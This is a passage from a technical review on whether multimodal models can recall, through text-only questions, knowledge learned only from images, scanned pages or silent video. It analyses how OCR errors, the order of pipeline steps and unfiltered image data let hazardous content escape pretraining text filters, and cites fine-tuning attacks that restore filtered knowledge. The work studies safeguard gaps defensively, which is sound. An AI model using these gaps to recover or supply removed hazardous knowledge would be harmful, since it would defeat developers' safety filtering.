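The entity studies compare the two cells in the top row. Recall of image-only facts through text-only queries is in the bottom left cell, and it can't be inferred from the size of the gap in the top row. With a much better vision encoder, Frozen might answer as well from pictures as from names, which would bring its modality gap to zero, but it still could not recall any image-only fact in answer to a text-only query. A large gap doesn't show that recall would fail, either. A model that skips its working whenever a maths problem is an image may still have stored the contents of its training images.

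The tests show that one set of weights can hold the knowledge needed for an answer and use it for one kind of input but not another. Naming the subject corrected most of the current models' recognition errors without further training. As with modal aphasia, a wrong answer does not show that the model lacks the fact.

The remedies for failures with images are harder to apply when the question is in text. A model that fails with a photograph can write down the subject's name and then use what it has learned from text about that name. A model asked about Arvenbrock in text already has the name, so the equivalent step would be to draw the picture. Only a unified model can do that, and drawing first helped Li and colleagues' models recall only some of the facts they could draw.

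Researchers could measure all four cells in one experiment by putting half of a set of invented jersey numbers in articles and the other half in pictures, then training one model on everything. They could ask for each number both by the player's name and with a portrait that hides the shirt. If the model recalled each number best when asked in the same form it had learned from, the difficulty would lie in crossing between modalities in either direction. If it could recall numbers from the articles when shown portraits, but could not recall numbers from the pictures when given names, text-only recall would be the harder direction, and small modality gaps in current models would not indicate how well they do it.

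## Text inside images: screenshots, scanned pages and slides

Suppose a football club scans an old match programme, and one line of the team list reads "Arvenbrock 10". The scan is a grid of pixels, like a photograph of Arvenbrock's jersey, but it already states the fact in words, with the name before the number. That is the order needed to answer a typed question about his number. A text-only filter cannot find this line until optical character recognition (OCR) software has converted the pixels to text.

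Many developers run OCR on pages like this before training and add the transcripts to the rest of their text. Others train on the page images themselves, and the model learns to read them. A text filter that runs after OCR can check the transcripts. If pages stay as images, the training target determines how much of their text a filter could check and how strongly the model learns it.

### Transcribing pages before training

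Text corpora now include text from very large numbers of PDFs. *FinePDFs* (2025) reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, started with 1.29 billion files from the web and extracted more than 3 trillion tokens. InfoQ's *Hugging Face Releases FinePDFs* (2025) reports that the finished corpus contains 475 million documents in 1,733 languages.

A PDF exported from a word processor records each letter and its position, so a simple parser can recover the text. A scan contains only a picture and needs OCR. The best OCR systems are vision-language models that run on GPUs, and the team could not afford to run one on every file, so it trained a small classifier to pick out the files that needed OCR. The classifier's F1 score, which combines the share of flagged files that are scans with the share of scans it flags, was 0.71 on a test set that probably included only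 about 45 scans. The team then set the classifier's threshold to find as many scans as its budget allowed.

If the classifier misses the match programme, the parser finds no words in it and Arvenbrock's number never enters the training text. Some scans come with a transcript from older software, but the transcript may be poor. *Building a Strong Instruction Language Model for a Less-Resourced Language* (2026) describes running OCR again on Slovene documents, many of which already had old transcripts.

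Other developers transcribe more of their PDFs with OCR models. For *Olmo 3* (2025), an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, the developers collected 238 million PDFs and processed them with olmOCR, a model that reads an image of each page. They kept 156 million documents after discarding unsuitable files, failed transcriptions and duplicates. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the company Reflection, describes a similar pipeline with more checks on the output. One check detects pages where the OCR model got stuck repeating text, with 92.0% recall and 89.5% precision.

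### The order of transcription and filtering

FinePDFs, Olmo 3 and Beam all filter the text of their PDFs after transcription. The filters they describe for these documents mainly remove spam, personal data, duplicates and unreadable pages. A filter for hazardous content could run at the same point, where it would also check the text of scanned pages. The table shows how its coverage depends on the order of the steps.

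| Order of steps | What the filter reads | What can still reach the model |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribe, filter, train on transcripts | The transcript | Lines that OCR errors hide from the filter |
| Filter, transcribe, train on transcripts | File names, captions or an old transcript | Everything on the page, as text |
| Transcribe, filter, train on transcripts and page images | The transcript | The page image, unless the developer removes it too |
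| Train on page images without transcribing them | File names and captions | Everything on the page, as pixels |

The second order can occur when one team filters a web corpus and another later adds transcripts of the images. The third can occur when a developer builds its text and image collections separately. If the filter removes the transcript of the programme, the developer also has to find and delete the scan, which is easy if both have the same file number.

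It is harder if the image collection contains a different scan of the same programme. Lowry-Duda, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional Books — Enriched Text*, processed 983,003 scanned library volumes and found that two scans of the same page usually produce slightly different text. They gave each page a 128-bit fingerprint based on short strings of characters and treated two pages in a volume as duplicates if their fingerprints differed by at most 6 bits. A search for identical text would often fail to match filtered transcripts to other scans, but a developer could use similar fingerprints instead.

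These pipelines start from PDFs, so they miss a screenshot of the team list that a fan posts as an ordinary image file. Software that extracts text from web pages normally ignores what is inside images too, but the screenshot may still enter a collection of images and captions. Slides may reach a PDF pipeline if someone shares the original file, but pictures of slides are handled like screenshots.

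A developer can close much of this gap by transcribing images for the filter, even if the model never trains on the transcripts. Wei, Sun and Li (2025) report in *DeepSeek-OCR* that their system can process 33 million pages a day on 160 GPUs. At that rate, a billion pages would take about a month.

### How OCR errors affect a filter

A filter that runs after transcription can check only the text that the OCR software produced. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) estimates the error rate in 3.1 billion words of scanned Polish text from before 1918. Its detectors flagged 1.83% of the words as suspicious, compared with 0.26% in a collection of clean transcriptions. The difference, 1.57 percentage points, is its estimate of the true error rate. Errors were widespread. The median document had 1.59% of its words flagged, and the maximum was 20.89%.

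Suppose a keyword filter looks for the name "Arvenbrock", and OCR turns each mention into something else with probability e. If the errors are independent, the filter misses a document that mentions him n times with probability

eⁿ.

At an error rate of e = 1.57%, it misses 1.57% of the documents that name him once and about 0.02% of those that name him twice. OCR is more likely to damage a longer phrase. At the same error rate, it would damage at least one word of a three-word phrase 4.6% of the time (1 − 0.9843³).

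Real errors are not independent, because a stain or an unusual typeface can spoil every mention on a page. An average over all words may also understate the risk for rare names. In *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026) corrupted the meaning of sentences and words to test how much DeepSeek-OCR relies on context. Its accuracy fell from about 90% to 20%, while traditional OCR systems, which use separate steps to find and recognise text, were much more robust. A single invented name in ordinary prose is a milder test, but a model that relies this heavily on context is more likely to misread "Arvenbrock" than "goalkeeper", and it may write a plausible name instead of obvious nonsense.

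An OCR error that hides a fact from a filter can also prevent the model from learning it correctly. If OCR writes "Arvenhrock 10", the model learns the number of someone called Arvenhrock. It might connect the misspelled name to the correct one from context, especially if the misspelling is slight, but there is little reason to expect this from one misread page. If OCR misreads the number instead, a filter that searches for the name can still find the page.

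A few misspelt words should affect a classifier less than a keyword filter, because a classifier uses the whole passage. Poor transcription can still affect it, though. *Wieszcz-XIX* cites earlier work in which language-processing tools, a category that includes content classifiers, performed worse as OCR quality fell. Some pipelines also keep very poor transcripts. In *Data Darwinism Part I* (2026), the filter for garbled text removes a document only if more than half of its characters are garbled.

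A classifier may also read only part of a long document. For FinePDFs, Hugging Face's quality classifiers scored the first 2,048 tokens and, in documents of more than 10,000 characters, the last 2,048. This saves compute and is sensible for judging a document's general quality. But it covers only about 4% of a 100,000-token report, so a content filter that worked the same way would miss a team list in the middle.

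Transcripts can also leave out words that are visible on the page. Hugging Face found that the text its parser extracted from charts was often a jumble of letters, tick labels and isolated numbers, and removed it if too few of its characters were letters. *LightOnOCR* (2026) describes training data for a newer OCR model in which a standard placeholder replaces a full-page image. Both choices make the text cleaner, but a model also trained on the page images still receives these labels and pictures, even though their contents never passed through the filter.

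OCR models can also make the opposite error and invent text. The model that Hugging Face used did this fluently on about 0.1% of pages, mostly blank or decorative ones. For one blank page with decorative handwriting, it produced three paragraphs on networks in modern society. The team removed these errors by checking pages whose transcripts began the way invented ones typically did. A filter run on the transcripts would test the invented text, not the picture it came from.

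### What enters the loss when pages stay as images

If a developer trains on page images, the model may learn from four kinds of target.

| Training target | Words from the page in the text loss |
|---|---|
| Transcription | All of them |
| An answer to a question about the page | Only those in the answer |
| The next patch of the page | None |
| The whole page, generated from a prompt | None |

Transcription is a form of understanding training in which the target is the text on the page. The string "Arvenbrock 10" therefore appears in the training data as text, and the fact is no longer found only in an image. A filter could scan the target just as it scans a web page.

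Transcription targets usually come from a separate pipeline, so a developer who filters only the main text corpus would leave them unchecked. Wei and colleagues, for example, collected 30 million PDF pages and extracted their text with a parser, then used other OCR models to label about 4 million of them in more detail. They also took 20 million images from two large web collections and labeled the text in them with OCR software.

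Although transcription puts the page's words into the text loss, it may teach a model less about them than ordinary text does. For the token "10", the loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives it. The gradient of this loss with respect to the model's raw score for "10" is

p − 1.

In a typed team list, the model has to predict the number from the name. If it gives "10" a probability of 0.01, the gradient is −0.99, which strongly pushes it to associate Arvenbrock with 10. In transcription, the number is in the input. A model that can already read might give it a probability of 0.99, so the gradient is only −0.01. The model can keep the loss low by copying the numbers, without learning which name each one belongs to.

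Heavy compression might lead a model to memorise more of its training pages, because it makes the text harder to read. Wei and colleagues report a precision of 97% when a page has fewer than ten text tokens for every visual token, but only about 60% at twenty. At twenty, the model has to predict many words from context, and having memorised that Arvenbrock wears 10 would help. The link between compression and memorisation is a prediction from the form of the loss, and neither DeepSeek-OCR paper tests it.

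When a model is trained on questions about a page, much less of the page contributes to the loss. If the programme lists 22 players and the only question asks for the goalkeeper's number, the model isn't rewarded for learning Arvenbrock's number. Wen and colleagues, for example, trained models on portraits with printed numbers but used only the name as the target, and the models could almost never state the numbers afterwards.

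With next-patch prediction, the target contains no text tokens, but the order of the team list helps because each name comes before its number. The model has to predict the patch showing the number from the patches showing the name. It can't copy the number, which hasn't appeared yet, so learning the association improves its predictions. To answer a typed question, it would still need to retrieve that association from the typed name and produce the number as text.

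### Models trained on rendered text

Some language models take all their input as images of text. PIXEL, from 2023, splits an image of a line of text into patches, hides some of them and learns to restore the missing pixels. *Reading Time Modeling with Pixel-Based Language Models* (2026) explains that such models need no fixed vocabulary, so they can take in scripts that an ordinary tokeniser handles badly. Researchers have also used them on historical documents that nobody has transcribed, which a text filter could not screen.

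*Beyond Clean Accuracy* (2026) describes later versions that predict text patches in order or cover many languages. Sun and colleagues describe screenshot language models that also learn by predicting hidden patches. Probing studies have found that PIXEL-type models learn some grammar and meaning from pixels alone, so a model can learn about language without a text loss.

However, these models cannot test cross-modal transfer. A model like PIXEL has no text tokens, so researchers have to give it the question as an image too. If it learned Arvenbrock's number from a page and then recalled it from a rendered question, both the page and the question would be images. It is an open question whether a model that also has a text vocabulary can learn the number from an image and recall it when someone types the name.

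### The closest evidence on recall

No experiment found so far has taught a model invented facts only through page images and then tested recall with text-only questions. *Scalable Visual Pretraining for Language Intelligence* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. The researchers continued the pretraining of four models on a collection of scientific PDFs, either as parsed text or as page images. With images, the model predicted a vector for the next non-blank patch. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same written examples and tested it on text-only benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

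| Model | MMLU-Pro: neither / parsed text / page images | GPQA Diamond: neither / parsed text / page images |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 | 82.3 / 83.9 / 85.1 | 77.8 / 76.2 / 79.3 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 47.2 / 50.6 / 51.5 | 27.5 / 30.2 / 33.1 |
| Qwen 3 | 81.2 / 81.5 / 81.9 | 75.1 / 74.9 / 77.1 |
| Llama 3.1 | 59.5 / 60.6 / 62.8 | 39.7 / 43.9 / 47.1 |

Training on page images gave better results than training on parsed text in all eight comparisons, and in all eight on two other benchmarks. It used about 20 billion visual tokens, compared with 80 billion tokens of parsed text. Some of the differences are small, but such a consistent pattern is unlikely to be luck. Training on pixels without any text target can evidently improve a model's answers to typed questions.

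Zhang and colleagues' results do not establish their conclusion that the models absorbed knowledge from the visual content of the documents, though it may be right. Both versions trained on the same additional text corpus, which could account for part of the improvement over the starting models. Parsed text may also be a weak baseline, since parsing can garble equations and tables. Qwen 3.5 scored lower on GPQA after training on parsed text than without any extra pretraining, so some of the advantage of images may come from avoiding that harm.

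The improvement may also have little to do with particular facts. In *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*, even plain coloured backgrounds improved a model's predictions of text. Scientific pages contain far more than coloured backgrounds do that could help with a science exam, but a benchmark score cannot show whether a model recalled a statement from a page or became better at reasoning in general. Most of the facts in those PDFs probably also appear in text the models had already been trained on.

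The study does report that image and text vectors became more alike, which should help recall. In Qwen 3.5, the average cosine similarity across 100 matching pairs of images and texts from scientific documents rose from 0.631 to 0.907. This could be partly because all image vectors moved closer to all text vectors. A stricter measure, the mutual nearest-neighbour score for ten neighbours, rose only from 0.395 to 0.496 (chance would be about 0.10).

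Experiments with planted facts gave much weaker results. After generation training, the three models that Li and colleagues tested stated no book titles and only one jersey number between them, although SenseNova-U1 drew most of both correctly. The titles and numbers are text inside images, so a model could reproduce a printed string without being able to type it.

These zeros may not carry over to transcription training, which makes a model write every title it reads, something it never has to do when learning to draw titles. Transcription also gives the model practice with far more names and numbers than the 25 jerseys and 25 books in the bridging examples. But it always lets the model copy the number from the image, whereas generation training makes the model produce the number from the name without seeing it first. Transcription could therefore lead to better recall than generation, or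 to almost none.

Researchers could settle this by inventing 5,000 players and dividing them into five equal groups. They would train one model on the numbers of four groups, each in a different form: typed team lists, page images with transcription, page images with questions about other players on the page, and page images with next-patch prediction. The fifth group would appear without numbers. They would then test recall with a text-only question about each player. Guessing would give about 10 right answers per group, with a standard error of about 3, so even 25 would be clear evidence of recall.

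To test the role of copying, the researchers could blur the number in some copies of each transcribed page while keeping it in the target text. The model would then have to supply the number from memory, as it does with typed text. If it recalled these numbers much better than the ones it could always read, copying would explain why transcription teaches so little. Most copies would have to stay legible, because if the number were never legible, the experiment would test only what the model learned from the target text.

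## Procedures learned from video without narration

Unlike a scanned page, a silent film of someone folding a paper boat may contain no words, yet a person who watches it can fold the boat and can usually write down the steps. Some developers already include raw video without text in pretraining. If a model learned the folds from such video, it might or might not be able to describe them later in answer to a text-only question.

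A procedure consists of steps in order, the conditions under which each step applies, and the quantities it needs. "Fold the left corner to the centre, then the right" gives only the order, while "Fry the onions over medium heat until golden, then add 200 grams of rice" also gives a temperature, a condition and an amount. A video without narration shows only some of this information.

| Part of a procedure | Folding a paper boat | Cooking rice |
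|---|---|---|
| Order of steps | Visible | Visible, unless the editor cut a step |
| Movements | Mostly visible, though hands cover some folds | Mostly visible |
| Changes in the material | Visible | Colour and texture visible, taste and smell not |
| Amounts | Visible as the number and position of folds | Rarely visible without a scale or measuring cup |
| Temperature | Not needed | Not visible unless the camera shows the dial |
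| Reasons | Not visible | Not visible |

A video only partly shows the conditions for each step. It may show that the onions were golden when the cook added the rice, but not whether she was waiting for the colour or for a timer. It also shows an order that works, but not which parts of the order matter. A cook who washes the rice before chopping the onions could have chopped the onions first, but a learner would need several videos of the same dish to find that out. Paper folding is a cleaner test than cooking because nearly everything a folder needs is visible on the screen.

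A model may miss part of a procedure because it receives only some of the video's frames. *Demo-ICL* (Dong, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gave models 32 frames from each video. For a ten-minute cooking video, that is about one frame every 19 seconds, so if the cook takes three seconds to add salt, there is about an 84% chance that no frame shows it.

A model that writes good folding instructions shows the kind of cross-modal transfer at issue here only if it learned the folds from video frames alone and is writing from memory. If a video came with the question, the model may be describing that video. If it trained on videos paired with written steps, the words could have come from the text.

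### Learning Go from pictures of the board

In *VideoWorld*, Ren, Wei and colleagues (2025) provide good evidence that a model can learn a procedure from frames. They turned about 10 million games of Go, played on a small 9-by-9 board, into videos in which stones appear one move at a time. A transformer with 300 million parameters learned to predict what comes next. To play, the model generates a picture of the board with a new stone, and a small separate network, trained on some labelled moves, identifies the move from the picture.

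The basic version learned slowly, because it had to predict hundreds of details in every frame when only one stone had changed. The researchers therefore added a compact representation of visual change. For each frame at time t, an encoder summarises the change up to each of the next H frames in a short code. A decoder then has to rebuild those later frames from the current frame and the codes, and training minimises

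Σₕ ‖x̂ₜ₊ₕ − xₜ₊ₕ‖²,

where x̂ is the rebuilt frame, x is the real one, and h runs from 1 to H (5 in the Go experiments). The decoder already has the current board and the codes can hold little information, so the codes mostly record new and captured stones. The transformer learns to predict these codes as well as the next frame.

The table compares the result with a transformer trained on moves written as symbols and with a version of the Go program KataGo that its developers tuned to play like a 5-dan human. "Best move" is the share of test positions in which the player chose the same move as the strongest KataGo version.

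| Player | Legal moves | Best move | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video only | 99.6% | 58.9% | 1998 |
| Video with codes for change | 99.7% | 88.1% | 2317 |
| Moves as symbols | 99.8% | 87.2% | 2308 |
| KataGo, tuned to 5-dan | 100% | 83.7% | 2253 |

On a board much smaller than the standard one, the model did slightly better than a program that imitates 5-dan players. Its lead of 64 rating points predicts a score of about 59% against that program. Ren and colleagues describe this result more loosely as a 5-dan professional level. The model cannot have played this well by memorising games, because by move 30 of its games against the strongest KataGo, none of the positions had appeared in training.

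The training videos gave the model expert play to imitate. In the games between humans, the researchers replaced each player's move with the one KataGo recommended. A smaller version of the model found the best move 75.7% of the time when trained with these replacements, compared with 34.8% when trained on the original moves.

The same design learned to control a simulated robot arm. After training on extra videos, it succeeded at 72.7% of block-pushing tasks, 91.0% of drawer tasks and 93.8% of light tasks, compared with 75.4%, 95.3% and 96.2% for a model trained on labelled actions. Each task came with a short typed instruction, such as "go push the red block right", so a few words were enough to retrieve a movement the model had learned from video. This resembles drawing Arvenbrock's jersey from his name, because the model answers a written request with pictures.

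### Playing well and stating the rules

VideoWorld cannot state the rules of Go because its output vocabulary contains only codes for frames and for changes between them. Adding text to the vocabulary would let researchers test whether the model can state the rules, but it might still fail, because next-frame prediction rewards it only for placing stones on legal points and not for describing which points are legal. Models that can both draw and write show modal aphasia for much simpler facts, such as the colour of a person's hair.

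The model may not even have learned the rules as a person would state them. Ren and colleagues infer from the high share of legal moves that it had mastered them, including the ko rule, which prevents a player from recapturing at once if that would repeat an earlier position. But a model that imitates strong play will seldom try an illegal move, even if it hasn't learned the rule against it. A score of 99.7% on the 56,000 test positions allows about 170 illegal moves. If the ko rule forbids a move the model would otherwise play in fewer positions than that, the model could get the same score without having learned the rule. Researchers could check by scoring only the positions where the ko rule forbids a move.

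Some of what the model learned can be viewed as pictures. When the researchers ran its predicted codes through the decoder, they got images of boards with the stones it predicted for the next few moves, including the opponent's. A person could describe that plan in words. Perhaps a second model that reads pictures could too, but its description would depend on its own vocabulary.

*VideoWorld 2* (Ren, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a successor to the original system, applies the approach to paper folding. It trains on minute-long, unlabelled real videos of people making things by hand. The original system failed on these videos, which the researchers attribute to codes that also recorded lighting, background and camera movement. In the new system, a pretrained video generator handles appearance, so the codes can mainly represent how the hands and the paper move. The system generates videos of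 paper folding in settings absent from its training data. The researchers score these videos on seven consecutive steps and report an improvement in success rate of up to 70%.

The new codes for similar actions are also more alike across settings, which might make them easier to put into words. If nearly the same code represents "fold the corner in" on every table and with every sheet of paper, a model might learn the phrase from a few captioned examples and apply it to folds that nobody has described. But the system produces video, so its success at folding is not evidence that this would work.

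### Instructions for a video that comes with the question

Multimodal models that produce text have trouble using a demonstration even when it is in their input. Dong and colleagues built 1,200 questions from narrated YouTube tutorials. In a typical question, the model receives the start of a video in which someone heats oil for Mexican rice, and must give the next step. For 500 questions, it also receives a written list of steps, and for another 500, a video of someone else making a similar dish. For the remaining 200, it must first choose a suitable video.

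A language model summarised speech transcripts into the steps used in this benchmark, and a vision-language model refined the steps using the clips. The models under test receive no subtitles. The table gives their accuracy without and with the demonstration.

| | Written demonstration | Video demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 26.0% → 32.8% | 26.2% → 28.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 24.2% → 45.0% | 25.2% → 25.6% |
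| Demo-ICL, 7B, trained for this task | 29.4% → 43.4% | 27.6% → 32.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro, with demonstration | 54.4% | 36.2% |
| People, with demonstration | 84.0% | 80.4% |

Written steps raised scores by 4.8 to 20.8 points for all nine open models that had no special training for the task. Video demonstrations changed their scores by −1.8 to +1.8 points, which is within the noise for 500 questions. Gemini's scores are less certain because the paper's introduction gives different figures, 46.6% and 32.0%. These models are no longer the best available, and newer ones may do better.

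The written steps describe the same video that the question is about, while the demonstration video shows a different cook. People did almost as well with the demonstration video as with the written steps, so it evidently contained what they needed. A further experiment removes some of the difference between the two kinds of demonstration. An intermediate version of Demo-ICL scored 30.4% with a related video and 38.6% with the complete target video, which included the answer. With speech transcripts and captions in place of clips, it scored 45.4%. Using a step described in words was apparently easier for the model than recognising the same step on screen.

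*Video-as-Experience* (Sun, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) compared silent and narrated tutorials directly. Its agent, which has about 9 billion parameters, operates a computer. If the agent judges that its first attempt at a task has failed, it writes guidance for itself from a tutorial video and tries again. The table gives success rates on two sets of computer tasks, with up to three attempts. The row without tutorials is for an earlier version of the model.

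| Source of guidance | OSWorld | CUA-Gym |
|---|---|---|
| No tutorials | 45.7% | 20.3% |
| Silent tutorials | 46.4% | 24.2% |
| Narrated tutorials | 50.0% | 26.3% |

With the agent unchanged, adding the soundtrack raised scores by 3.6 and 2.1 points. The paper reports gains of 6 and 5 points from sound, but those figures match a comparison with a different model. Silent tutorials added less than a point on OSWorld and nearly 4 on CUA-Gym, although the CUA-Gym figures come from only 220 tasks and each have a standard error of about 3 points. Computer tutorials also show the names of menus and buttons, so even the silent ones contain many of the words the agent needs, unlike a film of paper folding.

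Writing guidance from the video first seems to be important. Putting a tutorial video directly into the earlier model's input lowered its success rate on OSWorld from 43.5% to 38.7%. A model that answers from memory has no video to write guidance from, unless it can generate one.

*C³PO* (2026) includes a question type that separates what a video shows from what its narrator says. A muted video shows someone washing vegetables and then chopping them, while a synthetic voice begins with "First, chop the vegetables". The model has to name the step missing from the narration. Only the pictures show this step, but as in any test with familiar procedures, a model could guess the answer, because people usually wash vegetables before they chop them.

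### Training on clips paired with written steps

Other researchers teach models procedures by supplying step descriptions during training. *RECIPE* (Seminara, Furnari and Torresani, 2026) trains a planner to write the remaining steps of a procedure, given the goal and the first part. In the main version, a vision-language model first turns the video into a list of steps, and the planner, a text-only language model, continues the list.

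Its reward comes from words too. The researchers used speech transcripts from 1.2 million instructional videos, rewritten as captions, and ignored the frames. A score A between 0 and 1 measures how well a list of steps matches the most similar transcripts, in order. If h is the list so far and c is the model's continuation, its relative progress is

ρ = [A(h + c) − A(h)] / [1 − A(h)].

A continuation that raises the score from 0.5 to 0.6 has ρ = 0.2. The model receives a positive reward only when ρ reaches a threshold, so it gains nothing by rewording earlier steps.

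This raised the 7-billion-parameter planner's average rating from 39.2% to 46.6% on its training datasets and from 32.5% to 46.1% on new ones. In a smaller experiment, a 3-billion-parameter model processed the video directly. With steps written by people, its rating rose from 25.5% to 27.2% on its training dataset and from 36.5% to 37.1% on a new one. It trained on only one dataset, which may account for some of the difference.

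The ratings come from a language model that judges qualities such as logic, clarity and agreement with a reference, so a plausible plan can score well even if it differs from what the video showed. For a tomato and mozzarella salad, the trained planner ended with ten minutes in the refrigerator, a step that isn't in the reference. The plan still scored 23 out of 30, against 14 for the untrained model. Chilling the salad is a reasonable suggestion from an assistant, but in a test of memory it would be a made-up step.

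In *Learning Procedural-aware Video Representations through State-Grounded Hierarchy Unfolding*, Zhao, Huang and Lu (2025) took 10,588 steps from wikiHow, a website of written instructions, and had GPT-4o-mini describe how things look before, during and after each one. For "cut oranges", a description might say that the oranges are no longer whole and their flesh is exposed. Existing encoders then matched the descriptions to clips from 85,000 videos, and the matches served as training labels.

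Descriptions of visible states are a sensible way to connect instructions with pictures, but their benefit depended on the order of training. After training on tasks and then steps, a simple classifier predicted the next step correctly 36.0% of the time. Further training on states lowered this to 34.4%, and a second round on steps then raised it to 38.1%. The researchers attribute the improvement to the states, but they did not test a second round on steps without the training on states. The vision encoder had already learned from narrated video, so the system's training drew on text from narration, wikiHow and a language model.

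A language model trained on such descriptions could later write the recipe without being shown the video. It would be recalling text, and a text filter on the transcripts and step descriptions could have removed that information before training.

### A test of recall in words

A limited search found no study that trained a model on silent video of a procedure and then asked the model to write out the steps from memory. Researchers could run such a study with invented paper figures.

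Each figure would start as a square of paper with a red, a blue, a green and a yellow corner. A person would fold the four corners to the centre one at a time, in an order specific to that figure, and then open one of them again. The flaps meet without overlapping, so the finished paper looks the same in any order of folding. A model could learn which corner is open from the last frame alone, but it would need the sequence of frames to learn the order.

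The four corners can be folded in 24 orders and any one of them reopened, which makes 96 procedures. Five invented names for each procedure would give 480 figures. Each figure would appear in, say, 50 silent clips with different hands, tables and camera angles. A caption such as "Folding a tavik" would name the figure without describing the steps. The model would learn to generate the clip from the caption, so that in training it goes from the name to the procedure, as it must to answer the later questions.

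| Text-only query | What it tests | Right by guessing |
|---|---|---|
| In what order do you fold in the corners of a tavik? | The whole sequence | 1 in 24 |
| Which corner comes straight after the red one? | Order, forwards | 1 in 3 |
| Which corner comes straight before the red one? | Order, backwards | 1 in 3 |
| Which corner do you open again? | A detail in the last frame | 1 in 4 |

The questions about the red corner apply only to figures in which another corner comes before or after it. A model that generates video frame by frame learns to predict later frames from earlier ones, so the reversal curse suggests that it would do better on questions about what comes after the red corner than on questions about what comes before it. This reasoning doesn't apply to video generators that produce all the frames of a clip together. The separate questions also matter because scoring whole sequences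 is harsh. A model that gets each step of a seven-step procedure right 80% of the time, independently, would get the whole procedure right only 21% of the time.

Random guessing would produce about 20 correct orders out of 480, with a standard error of about 4.4, so 34 would be good evidence of recall. As with the jersey numbers, a stronger control is to train a second model on the same names and captions, but with the procedures reassigned among the figures.

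Some extra figures should leave one corner unfolded, because a model that has learned only what these procedures are usually like would list all four corners. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026) uses a similar test with a video in the input. It cuts an action out of a clip and checks whether the model's description still includes it.

To confirm that the model had learned the procedures, the researchers could ask it to generate a clip from each procedure's name and check the order of the folds. They should then show it new clips and ask it to describe the order in words. If it could not do this while viewing a clip, its failure on the text-only queries would show little about its memory. If it passed both checks but still could not answer the text-only queries, it would have modal aphasia for a procedure.

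Bridging examples, with written instructions for half of the figures, could then show whether the difficulty is easy to remove. The model would need only four colour words, and each would come up many times in practice, so the task is more like the one with badges than the one with jersey numbers. A unified model could also generate the clip before answering, and the researchers should score those answers separately.

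A cooking version could measure made-up details as well as recall. The clips would show an invented dish going into an oven whose dial is out of view, and no text would give the temperature. A model that wrote "bake at 180 degrees" would be inferring the temperature from other recipes, even if it recalled every visible step in the right order.

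## What unfiltered images mean for a model whose text was filtered

Two recent studies found that filtering the training text can keep a model from learning about a subject, and that the effect is hard to undo. Both used models trained only on text, so they could not test whether a model would learn from images what the filter had removed.

### What a text filter achieves

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents on a sensitive area of biology. They tested the models on harmless public questions used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge.

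Their full filter has two stages. A keyword search flags the 8.4% of pretraining documents that contain at least two terms from a blocklist, which a language model compiled from 24,453 documents on the subject. A small classifier then reads the flagged documents and decides which to remove. It used 0.83% as much computation as training the model did. The researchers also tried a stricter filter that removes every flagged document. Both of their main filtered models used the stricter filter during pretraining, and one switched to the two-stage filter for a final phase of training on selected data.

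The filtered models did no better than guessing on the stand-in questions when they had to judge each answer separately, and they did worse than the unfiltered model when they could compare the options. The researchers found no loss of ability on other subjects.

They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text about the subject. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added after pretraining. The researchers acknowledge that this resistance is still small in absolute terms, since each attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. They suspect that an attacker would find it harder to collect good text on a hazardous subject than to pay for the computation.

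A filtered model can still use information in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage that contained the answer, the filtered models did well on 1,000 questions about the subject. The same is probably true of pictures. If a user uploads a diagram, a model that reads diagrams well may be able to explain it without recalling anything about the subject.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) compared removing individual tokens from training data with removing whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for harmful knowledge. Their models had 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and trained on educational web pages. At the largest size, an unfiltered model could match the token-filtered model's loss on medical text with less than 1/7,000 of the training computation. For document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. Both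 methods became more effective as the models grew.

When Rathi and Radford deliberately mislabelled some tokens, though, even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective. They also warn that a very capable model might learn from the few examples the filter misses. If a little missed text can matter this much, a large collection of unfiltered images might matter too, provided the model can use what it learns from them when answering text-only questions.

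### Five conditions for a leak

Suppose a developer removes all text about repairing mechanical watches but keeps photographs of open watches, scanned repair manuals and silent videos of watchmakers at work. A text-only question can retrieve what the filter removed only if all of these are true:

1. The visual data contains the material.
2. The filtered text does not, because otherwise the model could have learned it from text.
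3. Learning the material from the visual data lowers the training loss.
4. Training stores it in weights that the model uses when it answers a typed question.
5. The model can state enough of it, accurately enough, to be useful.

The argument is only as strong as its weakest condition.

### What developers remove from images

Some developers have filtered images for different content than text. In the system card for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, OpenAI says it filtered training data for harmful content and information hazards, and its image-generation datasets for explicit content. A filter for explicit images would not remove a photograph of a watch's gears.

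Open projects describe similar filters. *MONET* (2026) presents a public collection of captioned images. Its developers removed any image that at least one of three classifiers flagged as "not safe for work". This filter and a check against a vetted list together removed 2.1% of the pool, leaving 118.6 million images. *Xuanwu* (2026) describes a multimodal model for content platforms. In its image and video data pipeline, a safety model screens some of the data for explicit and other prohibited content, and removes about 17.2% of what the developers call high-risk dynamic data.

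Public statements about the leading commercial models are more general. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content*, the model trained on more than 10 trillion tokens of text, "curated and filtered for quality and safety", and on more than a billion images, including diagrams, which OpenAI also filtered. Anthropic states on its Transparency Hub that it used several data cleaning and filtering methods for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Outsiders cannot tell from such statements whether a subject removed from the text is also missing from the images. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several developers mentioned filtering their pretraining data, but none gave precise details of what they removed or how they checked the result.

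Some models were therefore plausibly trained on text filtered to remove a subject and on images that still contain it, but none has been publicly identified.

### Captions written by software

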